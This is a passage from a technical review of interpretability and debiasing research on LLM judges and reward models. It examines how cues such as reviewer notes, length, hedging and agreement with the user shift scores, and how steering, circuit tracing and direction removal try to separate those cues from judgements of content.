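It might be reasonable to mark an answer down because earlier reviewers disliked it. Three graduate students checked this by comparing 250 pairs of answers for each of four cues, and on average they rated the two versions almost equal. However, they saw both versions and could tell that the answer had not changed, while the judge saw only one. The judges also may not have seen the question. The paper describes a prompt containing a question and an answer, but the templates it prints have a place only for the answer.

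To find a cue's direction, the researchers recorded the activations of three open-weight judges at the last token before the score. They paired each original answer with a version containing the cue, and kept only pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points the expected way. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the original answer from those for the version with the cue. One estimate of the direction is the average of these differences. Another comes from a classifier that separates ordinary answers from those whose activations the cue had shifted most.

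The two kinds of estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction. Unrelated directions would score close to 0 in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the estimates partly agree. But a single direction explained only 39 to 47% of the variation in the differences for each cue, while five directions explained 83 to 89%, so a small subspace describes each cue more accurately than a single direction does.

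### Steering scores up and down

The researchers tested each direction by steering. If h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the cue's direction with length 1, and α is the strength, the judge continues its computation from

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should make the judge score an ordinary answer as if it carried the unfavourable cue, and a negative α should undo the cue's effect on an answer that does carry it. As separate controls, the researchers added a random direction at the same layer and strength, and the direction for a different cue.

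They measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which scores must move to turn one distribution of scores into the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were:

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reviews | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
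| No revision or review | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Steering along a cue's own direction moved the scores about 6 to 11 times as far as steering along a random direction, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the effect. Steering towards poor reviews moved the scores about twice as far as the written note did (3.43 points against 1.66). The researchers had searched for the steering strength that moved scores furthest without producing invalid output or disrupting the ranking of answers more than the note did.

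Directions for other cues also had a larger effect than random ones. *Inside the Unfair Judge* attributes this to a subspace that the biases share. However, the researchers estimated all the unfavourable directions from pairs in which the score had dropped by at least two points, so part of what the directions share could be a general direction for low scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each cue's own direction worked better than the others. But if a direction partly represents low scores in general, subtracting it could also reduce the judge's penalty for genuine mistakes.

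### How much of the test steering meets

Subtracting a cue's direction removed 52 to 62% of the shift in Llama's scores for the three cues tested, and 45 to 54% on answers not used to estimate the direction. Having a language model rewrite the answer neutrally removed only 9 to 15%. These results partly meet the first half of the two-way test, since the intervention removes about half of the cue's effect.

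The evidence that steering preserves the judge's assessment of content is weaker. It consists of the rank correlation between the scores after steering and the judge's scores for the original answers, which was 0.67 to 0.83 for the settings that removed the most bias. When the researchers required a correlation of at least 0.85, steering removed 38 to 45% of the shift.

A rank correlation cannot detect an intervention that shrinks every difference in score, as in the earlier example. It also measures agreement with the judge's original scores, including any mistakes in them. The benchmarks have answer keys, so a better test would give the judge both the question and the answer, then compare the score gap between right and wrong answers before and after steering. The study does not settle the second half of the test, because it has no intervention that stops the judge from assessing content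 but preserves the effect of a cue.

The written cues provide some evidence that a judge does not simply assess the content and then deduct a fixed amount for a bad review. A fixed deduction would preserve the ranking of answers, apart from ties, but scores given with the note about poor reviews had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the original scores. The average deduction also varied by type of question, from 1.03 points for medical research to 2.46 for common sense. Separate parts of the judge could still handle the note and the answer if their effects do not simply add.

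### Predicting which scores will fall

The researchers also used the directions to predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. They measured how far each answer's activations lay along the directions at every layer and trained a linear classifier on these measurements. On three benchmarks held out of training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that, given one answer whose score fell and one whose score did not, it would rank the two correctly 82% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which predicted the outcome from the text alone, scored about 0.62 on the same benchmarks.

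The advantage over text is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini had no training on the task, while the linear classifier learned from the judge's own scores. The test used new benchmarks but the same seven kinds of cue, and some cues lower scores much more than others. On Llama-3.1-8B, poor reviews lowered scores by 1.56 points on average, and an emotional tone by only 0.07. A text classifier that only learned to recognise each cue could therefore make useful predictions. Leaving one kind of cue out of training would be a stricter test of whether the directions represent something general about bias.

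*Inside the Unfair Judge* claims only that moving activations along a cue's direction is enough to change the score. The judge may normally reach its biased score by another route. To find out which routes carry the cue's effect, the paper suggests path patching, which restores the activations along one route at a time. An ablation by Maiya and colleagues shows why this distinction matters. They removed a direction that predicted good answers, and the judges' accuracy hardly changed.

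### Separating the judgement from the output format

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, look for a different division inside judges. They first observe that a judge may give conflicting verdicts when only the requested format changes. In their example, Gemma-3-12B rates the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether they are similar.

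They studied five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, Yelp reviews, and RewardBench. For each task, they made pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different correct ratings. They summarised the model's output as an expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. For example, a judge that gives 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3 has an expected rating of 4.3.

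The researchers then looked for the connections, or edges, that make the expected rating differ between the two prompts. An edge carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, to another component. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task, too many to test individually, so they estimated each edge's effect as

(sender's output on prompt A − sender's output on prompt B) · (gradient at the receiver).

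The gradient measures how much the expected rating would change if the receiver's input changed slightly. If the sender's output differs by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 rating points. The calculation needs only one backward pass per pair to cover every edge.

To check these estimates, they ran the model on prompt B and set the highest-ranked edges to their values from prompt A. Suppose the expected rating is 4.2 for A and 2.2 for B. If changing some edges this way raises B's rating to 4.1, those edges recover 1.9/2.0 = 95% of the difference. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference, while random edges recovered almost none. The four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on Yelp and RewardBench, and Llama-3.1-8B on entailment and Yelp.

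Feldhus and colleagues repeated the tracing with a yes-or-no version of each task and compared the two sets of edges. They call the overlap the Latent Evaluator, an evaluator shared by both formats. The edges in only one set form branches that turn the judgement into a rating or a yes-or-no answer. On the grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B belonged to the shared evaluator, 9 only to the rating branch and 5 only to the yes-or-no branch.

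### Removing the shared evaluator

If the shared evaluator specialises in judging, removing it should harm judgement much more than other abilities. Feldhus and colleagues set the outputs of its components to zero, and the models' ratings collapsed. They also tested the models on factual questions and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random components. These are the results for questions about clinical knowledge:

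| Model | Intact | Shared evaluator removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |

The paper calls the first four models modular because removing the evaluator generally did no more harm to their factual knowledge than removing random components. This is a lenient standard for the two smallest models. Both lost about 30 points without the evaluator, but their random controls fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so almost any result would have looked better. The larger models are clearer evidence because they kept nearly all their factual knowledge, although removing random components did no harm to Gemma-3-27B on these questions either.

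Gemma-3-12B is the exception. Without the evaluator, it did far worse on clinical knowledge than its random control. Removing three of the evaluator's attention heads lowered the model's score from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. In this model, some components that matter for judging also matter for answering factual questions.

The researchers then tested whether the shared evaluator could carry a judgement from one format to the other. They copied its activations from a prompt that should receive five stars into a yes-or-no prompt that the model would normally answer "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. But across all the models, the success rate was at least 90% in only 6 of the 24 combinations they report, and below 10% in 11.

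Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to the format-specific branches, which may not work with activations from another kind of prompt. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations could also be format-specific in those cases. Steering along a single direction in the evaluator changed the output in some cases where copying everything failed, which supports their explanation. But the evidence for a judgement that transfers freely between formats comes mainly from one model.

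### A shared evaluator can still be heuristic

Feldhus and colleagues found a division between judging and output formatting, not between heuristic and deliberate evaluation. A judge that prefers the long answer about 91 could compute that preference in the evaluator both formats share, and so make the same mistake in both, giving the answer 5 out of 5 in one and "Yes" in the other.

Their edges probably do respond to content on the simpler tasks. Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so length cannot explain the change in rating, and on the similarity task the change must come from the sentences themselves. But the study doesn't change a cue while keeping the content fixed, so it cannot show whether a note about poor reviews passes through the same evaluator. It meets neither half of the two-way test.

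Researchers could use the same method to trace one set of edges from pairs of answers that differ only in a note about reviews, and another from pairs that differ only in correctness. If the sets barely overlapped, researchers could remove each in turn and check whether this affected only the judge's response to the corresponding difference. If they overlapped heavily, the shared components might still represent the note and correctness along different directions, so researchers would also have to test interventions on those directions.

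### How two judges rate summaries

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, follow a rating through the layers of two judges trained specifically to evaluate text. Themis is based on Llama-3-8B and Prometheus on Mistral-7B, and each has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. GPT-4o inserted one error into each summary of a news article and recorded which words it had changed. The judges then read the article with either the original or the edited summary and gave a rating from 1 to 5.

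The researchers copied activations from the run with the original summary into the run with the error and calculated

effect = (output after copying − output with the error) / (output without the error − output with the error).

An effect of 1 means that copying at one place fully restored the judge's original output, and 0 means it changed nothing. Repeating the copying at different layers and words showed where information about the error affected the rating.

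The error first mattered at the changed word, in layers 0 to 5. In Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 then moved information about the error to the final position, where the judge produces its rating. After layer 15, the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, had a growing effect on the output. The sequence was similar in Prometheus, but attention affected the final position across a wider range of layers.

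Vasava and Jiang also applied the logit lens at the final position. In Themis, the five rating tokens had almost no probability until about layer 22, and their probability rose sharply around layer 26. In Prometheus, the rise came around layer 25. The rating becomes readable as a number at these layers, but the information that determines it may be present much earlier. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, copied activations usually changed the verdict at layers well before the logit lens could show it.

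### What the base model already does

Vasava and Jiang repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B without Themis's additional training. The base model moved information to the final position at similar layers, and its rating became readable around layer 28. Before layer 15, its feed-forward blocks had an average effect of 0.056 on the output at the final position, compared with 0.010 in Themis. Training Themis as a judge seems to have reduced the effect of these early blocks and made the rating readable two layers sooner, while leaving most of the sequence unchanged.

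The paper also says that the later blocks had about the same effect in both models, 0.131 in the base model and 0.125 in Themis. The second figure appears to cover only errors in names, since the Themis average over all eight error types was 0.151. This small discrepancy doesn't affect the main conclusion.

Vasava and Jiang argue that the judges follow a structured procedure rather than an ad hoc shortcut, but a heuristic judge could show the same orderly sequence across its layers. Any judge that responds to a changed word has to process that word, carry information to the final position and produce a rating. A judge that marked summaries down for unusual names would do all of this without comparing the summary with the article. The base model shows a similar sequence, which makes it even less likely that the stages are specific to careful evaluation.

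### Whether the edited summaries test substance

Four of the eight types of edit change what the summary claims. They swap names, alter numbers or dates, make pronouns refer to the wrong person, or reverse the meaning with a negation or antonym. These edits test substance, because a judge generally needs the article to know that the new claim is false. The other four damage the writing with wrong prepositions or tenses, misspellings, or changes in order. A judge can detect most of these from the summary alone, but they are real faults, unlike shallow cues such as a reviewer's note or an author's identity.

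The study therefore does not set a cue against quality. It excluded changes of style because these affect many words at once, which makes the effect hard to trace. Changing the article to match the edited summary would test whether the judges use the article. If GPT-4o had replaced a name in the summary, for example, making the same replacement in the article would make the summary correct again. A judge that compares the two should then return to its original rating, while one that reacts to the unusual name should not.

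The judges seem to use many of the same layers for factual errors and errors in the writing, although the experiments offer only a limited comparison. When the researchers switched off each attention head separately, the heads with the largest effects in Themis were concentrated in layers 10 and 11 for both kinds of error. Errors in the writing also involved more heads in layers 7 to 9. In Prometheus, about 40% of the influential heads were in layers 10 to 15, roughly twice the share expected from an even spread. The two kinds of error also differed in Prometheus, but not in the same way as in Themis.

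Even when a judge uses the same layers for shallow cues and quality, separate parts within those layers could handle each. Switching off one head at a time shows how much that head matters, but a group of heads might still handle factual errors without affecting the response to bad grammar. Vasava and Jiang's factual edits would help find such a group. Completing the second half of the two-way test would still require switching off the group and checking whether a shallow cue continues to change the rating.

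The results also cover only edits that noticeably changed the judge's rating. Vasava and Jiang excluded pairs whose expected rating changed by less than 0.05 points, because the formula for the effect becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. Only about 50 to 70% of the factual edits and 25 to 40% of the edits to the writing passed this filter. Comparing the judge's activations on the excluded factual errors with those on the included ones could show whether the judge failed to detect the excluded errors or detected them without lowering the rating.

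### Judges that reason before scoring

Most of these internal measurements come from direct judges. Themis and Prometheus were told to output only a number, Feldhus and colleagues analysed the probabilities of ratings and labels, and the steering experiments in *Inside the Unfair Judge* prompted for a single integer.

Cues can still affect a judge's scores when it reasons first. *Inside the Unfair Judge* also tested GPT-4.1 with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Under a lenient grading prompt, unfavourable cues lowered its average score by 0.86 points with reasoning and 0.75 without. Under a strict prompt, they lowered it by 0.35 with reasoning and 0.36 without. The researchers could not examine GPT-4.1's activations, so these results do not show whether the cues acted in the same way with and without reasoning.

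A note about poor reviews could affect a reasoning judge's score directly or through the reasons the judge writes. Zaman and Srivastava separated these two routes for hints in multiple-choice questions. Activations recorded just before the score would combine both effects. To separate them, researchers could subtract the cue's direction only while the judge writes its reasons and, in a separate run, only when it gives the score. They would also need to test both interventions on answers with real errors, to check that the judge still finds the errors and lowers the score for them.

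## Can shallow cues be removed from a reward model without harming its judgement?

A scalar reward model is convenient for testing whether shallow cues can be separated from quality, because its last step is usually a weighted sum. The score is r = w · h, where h is the vector of activations at the last token and w is the vector of weights in the output layer. Researchers can subtract a vector from h or w and calculate exactly how each score changes. If the model handles length and correctness separately, they should be able to remove its response to length without changing its response to correctness.

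### Why accuracy can fall after a clean removal

If a shallow cue was useful evidence of which response people prefer, removing it lowers a reward model's accuracy on ordinary preferences even if nothing else changes. A drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that the removal damaged the model's ability to judge content.

In the earlier linear example, raters cared only about content, length had a correlation of 0.5 with content, and a model that misread content gave length a weight of 0.57. Its scores have a correlation of 0.76 with the true content. If researchers set the weight on length to zero, the model reads content exactly as before, but the correlation falls to 0.71 because the model has lost a clue to the content it misreads.

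Many length corrections go further. They estimate the average score at each length and subtract it, which removes the whole association between score and length, including the part that exists because better responses tend to be longer. For a model that reads content perfectly, the average score rises by 1 point with each standard deviation of length, although length has no influence on its scores. Subtracting that rise gives the model a bias it never had:

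| Model | Correction | Weight on length | Correlation of score with content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads content perfectly | None | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reads content perfectly | Subtract the average score at each length | −1 | 0.87 |
| Misreads content | None | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Misreads content | Set the weight on length to 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Misreads content | Subtract the average score at each length | −0.43 | 0.57 |

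*One Bias After Another* cites an observation by Bu and colleagues (2025) that existing length corrections often overcorrect and then perform poorly. Experiments by Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show where the cost falls. They tried two corrections on two reward models. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other uses regression to estimate how much of a score depends on length, then subtracts that part. On RM-Bench, where the correct response has the richer style in easy comparisons and the plainer style in hard ones, accuracy changed as follows:

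| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The regression nearly closed GRM's gap between easy and hard comparisons. It reversed FsfairX's gap, from 39 points in favour of elaborate responses to 20 points against them, while overall accuracy stayed the same.

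A length correction can also raise overall accuracy. On RewardBench, the same regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, with a gain of 8.0 points on pairs where the better response was shorter and a loss of 1.7 points where it was longer. The correction therefore tends to fail on prompts that deserve a long answer, but whether it lowers overall accuracy depends on how common those prompts are and how biased the model was.

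### Subtracting a direction

*One Bias After Another* removes a direction from the activations instead of adjusting the finished score. The direction p is the difference between the average activations with and without the cue, scaled to length 1. The researchers remove it much as Maiya and colleagues did, but with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p. When the output layer is a weighted sum, the removal changes each score by −α(p · h)(w · p). The size of the change therefore depends on both the response's component along p (p · h) and the weight the output layer gives that component (w · p).

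The cost to judgement depends on how far the direction for correctness overlaps with p. Suppose that w = (1, 2), that lengthening a response moves its activations by (1, 0), and that correcting an error moves them by a vector that is also of length 1. Removing p = (1, 0) always eliminates the 1-point bonus for length, but the reward for correcting the error changes by different amounts:

| Effect of correcting an error on activations | Overlap with length (cosine) | Reward before | Reward after |
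|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 1.52 | 0.56 |

The researchers tested length on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The researchers estimated the direction from pairs of padded and concise correct solutions. A reward model free of length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or padded.

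| Reward model | Concise correct solution: before → after | Padded correct solution: before → after | RewardBench 2: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 79.8% → 77.9% |
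| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 89.4% → 89.5% |

Removing the direction lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, by 37 points on the padded solutions, but did not harm its judgement. Its accuracy on the concise solutions was already no better than chance, and it had looked competent on the padded ones only because it favoured longer solutions. The four newer models undervalued padded solutions, perhaps because their developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity. Removing the direction recovered most of the accuracy that three of them had lost to this bias, but little for Skywork-Llama-8B.

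On RewardBench 2, no model lost more than 2.2 points after correction. The researchers call the corrected models "non-inferior", but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The measured losses are therefore better evidence than the test that the correction did little harm.

AllenAI-Llama-8B penalises padding in this test, but its scores on RewardBench 2 rise with length. Removing the direction increased the rank correlation between those scores and length from 0.369 to 0.441.

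The effect also held in a more practical setting, where a reward model picks the best of 64 responses to the same prompt. On mathematics problems, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

A regression-based correction did worse here. On general requests, it reduced the pooled correlation across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within a prompt rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The pooled figure mixes short answers to simple questions with long answers to hard ones, so reducing it does not necessarily help a model choose between two answers to the same question.

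### When a direction also carries useful information

The researchers applied the same method to hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer made the reward models, on average, 22.6 points less accurate at choosing it over a plainly stated wrong answer. Removing the hedging direction brought this penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points and changed RewardBench 2 scores little.

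But some preference for directness is reasonable when the answer is right. On arithmetic questions that Skywork-Qwen-8B could answer, it preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one 100% of the time before the bias was removed and 73.6% afterwards. On questions it got wrong, the rate fell from 99.7% to 60.8%. The corrected model still favoured directness more on questions it could answer, but removing the bias also removed much of this reasonable preference.

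Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers one response to another. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

The clearest trade-off appeared when the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers. A good reward model should favour "high" only when the answer is correct. They measured the rank correlation between the confidence label that each model preferred and whether the model had identified the correct answer:

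| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the other two models, which had used the labels more sensibly before removal. In those two models, the same directions evidently encoded both an indiscriminate preference for confidence and some information about whether confidence was warranted. Whether a cue can be separated from useful information therefore depends on the model as well as the cue.

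Results were also mixed for position, meaning where the correct option appears in a multiple-choice question. On the mathematics questions, removing the position directions reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at about 7.7.

### Why agreement with the user is harder to remove

To test whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user, the researchers selected questions that each model answered correctly, then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is" with a suggested answer. The models still favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. Failure to read the content cannot fully explain this, because the models had identified the right answers without the suggestion.

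Removing an agreement direction had inconsistent effects. On BigBench questions, it reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. On arithmetic, it increased how often AllenAI-Llama-8B did so from 75.6% to 88.7%. The removal also made correct suggestions less helpful. On BigBench questions that Skywork-Qwen-8B got wrong without a suggestion, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 57.0% of the time before the removal and 16.8% after.

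*One Bias After Another* concludes that agreement with the user shares a direction with useful signals. The fall in helpfulness is weak evidence for this. A model that gets a question right only when the user supplies the answer is relying on the user, so cleanly removing that reliance should reduce the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. The models still often accepted wrong suggestions on questions they could answer, which is stronger evidence that agreement is hard to remove.

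Length is easier to isolate than agreement with the user, partly because a response's length can change while its correctness stays fixed. A padded solution and a concise one can both be right, so the difference between them mostly reflects length. Agreement depends on the prompt as well as the response. The researchers estimated its direction by comparing a response that gives the user's answer with one that gives another answer, and such responses usually differ in correctness too. Unless the user's suggestions are suitably balanced between right and wrong, the direction will include some correctness.

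A reward model can ignore padding, but it should reward agreement when the user is right and penalise it when the user is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let g be +1 if the response agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be +1 if the user is right and −1 if not. The response is correct when the product g × t is +1. Subtracting a direction for g therefore helps only if the model also represents the product and gives it enough weight.

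The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell agreement with correct claims from agreement with incorrect ones. Given one case of each, it ranked them correctly 49 to 77% of the time, where 50% is chance. For padded and concise solutions, the figure was 84 to 100%. The comparison is imperfect because telling padded solutions from concise ones is more like detecting agreement, which should be easier than detecting whether the agreement is justified. The equivalent task for length would be to separate useful detail from padding.

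The paper treats sensitivity to the style of particular language models as another bias that resists linear correction. All five reward models gave somewhat different scores to responses typical of different models, with an average correlation of about 0.1. But the classifier results fit this view poorly. Style was detectable 66 to 85% of the time, and removing one direction lowered this to 53 to 62%, much as it did for length.

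### Splitting a direction into style and remainder

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) edits the output layer and leaves the activations unchanged. The researchers built 784 pairs of answers about law, policy and compliance. For each pair, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good answer to introduce one fault, such as invented authority or a missing caveat, and kept the length almost the same. They also used 419 pairs from LLMBar.

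For each reward model, they chose the three or four kinds of fault it handled worst. Using only pairs where the model had preferred the faulty answer, they averaged the difference in activations between faulty and good answers to get one direction per fault. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace these directions span, the new weights are

w′ = w − αPw.

Since w′ · h = w · (h − αPh), replacing w with w′ has the same effect as subtracting αPh, the scaled projection onto the subspace, from the activations. HARVE and the previous method differ in the directions they remove and how strongly they remove them.

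After the edit, average accuracy on the targeted faults across eight reward models rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. It was 69.6% after fine-tuning on a mixture that included the same kind of pairs. On faults the edit did not target, average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 80.9%, although accuracy fell by up to 1.9 points in three of the models.

The edit that produced these gains reversed the models' weight along the removed subspace, because it multiplies that weight by 1 − α and the selected α was above 1 for every model. For RM-Mistral, α was 2.5, so the edited model penalised those features 1.5 times as strongly as the original had rewarded them. RM-Mistral also had the largest gain on RM-Bench, from 44.4% to 65.1%. That test used only the hard comparisons, so a reversed style bias could account for the gain. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when they chose α.

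To find out what the directions contain, Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction s from the activations of the longest and shortest quarters of good answers. They divided each fault direction v into two parts:

v = (v · s)s + remainder.

The average cosine between v and s was 0.40. They then removed the style direction, the remainders and the complete fault directions in separate trials:

| What they removed | Change on targeted faults | Change on other faults |
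|---|---|---|
| Style direction | −0.8 points | +0.1 |
| Remainders | +5.3 | +0.7 |
| Complete fault directions | +16.7 | +2.1 |

Removing the style direction alone did not help on average, and it lowered InternLM2-reward 1.8B's accuracy by 15.4 points on targeted faults and 11.2 points on the others. In that model, the direction apparently carried information about quality. A general style direction explained few of the errors, which is unsurprising because the good and faulty answers were similar in length and register.

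Removing the complete directions improved accuracy by far more than the gains from removing each of the two parts added together, which Liu and colleagues attribute to directions that interact. A simpler explanation is that accuracy changes only when a verdict flips. With a linear output layer and the same α, the average changes in score on the pairs used to estimate v add up exactly, but the changes in accuracy need not. For example, a faulty answer might lead by 1 point. If removing style cuts the lead by 0.4 and removing the remainder cuts it by 0.8, neither removal alone changes the verdict, but both together do. The result therefore does not show that style and the other features interact inside the model.

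### Intervening on single neurons

Shinoda and colleagues' own method acts inside the network. They look for neurons whose activations rise or fall with one of five measurable cues: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When scoring a response, they fix those neurons at their median values over 500 validation examples. If m stands for the neurons' normal values and m* for the medians, the comparison between responses 1 and 2 changes from

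r(response 1, m₁) − r(response 2, m₂)

to

r(response 1, m*) − r(response 2, m*).

Once the neurons are fixed, differences between m₁ and m₂ can no longer affect the verdict. In one example, FsfairX originally scored a long, formatted answer that attributed autumn colours to an invented hormone 0.016 points higher than a short, correct one. With the neurons fixed, it scored the correct answer 0.063 points higher.

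The effects were very small. On RewardBench pairs where the better response was shorter, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 89.4% for GRM and from 77.9% to 78.0% for FsfairX. On RM-Bench, the gap between easy and hard comparisons narrowed from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM but widened from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX. The intervention fixed only 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's. An intervention that changes so little has little opportunity to cause harm, which weakens Shinoda and colleagues' claim that the absence of a trade-off is an advantage over length corrections.

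Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, which suggests that the models register these cues well before they compute a score. Like length corrections, fixing every neuron that correlates with length could remove some sensitivity to substance, because a neuron that responds to thorough explanations will also correlate with length. If length information also reaches the output through other neurons, fixing the selected ones will leave much of the bias in place.

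### Training separate parts

The remaining approach builds the separation into the model during training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, convert the activations h into two smaller vectors, c with 128 numbers and n with 512. Only c affects the score. They intend c to hold what makes a response good and n to hold everything else, such as length.

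The training loss has several terms. The usual Bradley–Terry loss makes c predict which response raters preferred. Two terms limit how much information c and n can hold, and a reconstruction term penalises the model if c and n together are not enough to rebuild h. A second output layer, the adversary, learns to predict the preference from n, while training adjusts the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. This pushes information that predicts the preference out of n.

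The new model had higher ordinary accuracy than a standard reward model, with 70.1% versus 67.9% on mathematics and 72.3% versus 70.6% on dialogue. On data from other sources, it gained 2.6 points in both areas. Its average score for correct mathematics solutions also hardly varied with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. However, this measurement does not hold content fixed, and a model whose scores are all closer together would have a smaller deviation whatever it relied on.

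Yang and colleagues also planted a cue in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to both kinds with a probability of 30%, so it no longer predicted which response was preferred. The standard model's accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and the new model's by 1.7, to 70.6%. If the phrase was added independently to each response, 42% of test pairs had it in only one. If the standard model always chose the response with the phrase in those pairs, and judged the rest with its normal accuracy, it would score about 62%, so it seems to have chosen that response nearly every time.

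The paper calls this a test of sycophancy, although a fixed opening phrase has nothing to do with whether the response endorses the user's belief. The result is still impressive, and the training loss does not readily explain it. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was preferred about 94% of the time. The loss makes c predict preferences and pushes predictive information out of n, so it should put the phrase in c, where the phrase would affect the score. The limit on information may have helped, since an earlier method with such a limit but no split lost only 4.0 points.

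### Editing the answer and changing it back

An answer-edit test examines such a split more directly. Researchers take a correct mathematics solution, change only its final answer to a wrong one, and record the change in c, n and the score. Then they restore the correct answer. If c holds the substance, it should change when the answer becomes wrong and return when the answer is restored, while n should barely move. Padding the solution without changing its answer should move n and leave c nearly unchanged. The two edits together provide the two-way test that separability requires.

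A model could pass this test without checking any mathematics, by noticing that the wrong final answer contradicts the working above it. Changing an early step and carrying the error through to the end would make the wrong solution consistent and the test harder. Researchers could also run both versions on models corrected by the other methods, since the change in score after an answer edit measures sensitivity to content with length held fixed, which accuracy on ordinary preferences cannot isolate.

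### What theory can promise

Identifiability theory concerns whether unlimited data would be enough to determine hidden factors such as content and length. Ng and colleagues' *Debiasing reward models by representation learning with guarantees* (2025) belongs to this line of work. Any such guarantee depends on assumptions about how the responses and labels were produced.

Suppose c and n are single numbers, independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the activations are mixtures of the two. Then c′ = (c + n)/√2 and n′ = (c − n)/√2 are also independent and normal with variance 1, and a decoder can rebuild the activations from them as well as it can from c and n. We therefore cannot tell from the activations alone which pair contains the real factors.

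Training on preference labels can settle the choice, but it selects whatever predicts those labels. As the linear example showed, that can include length, either because the model misreads content or because raters like longer responses. In both cases, training would place length in the part that determines the score.

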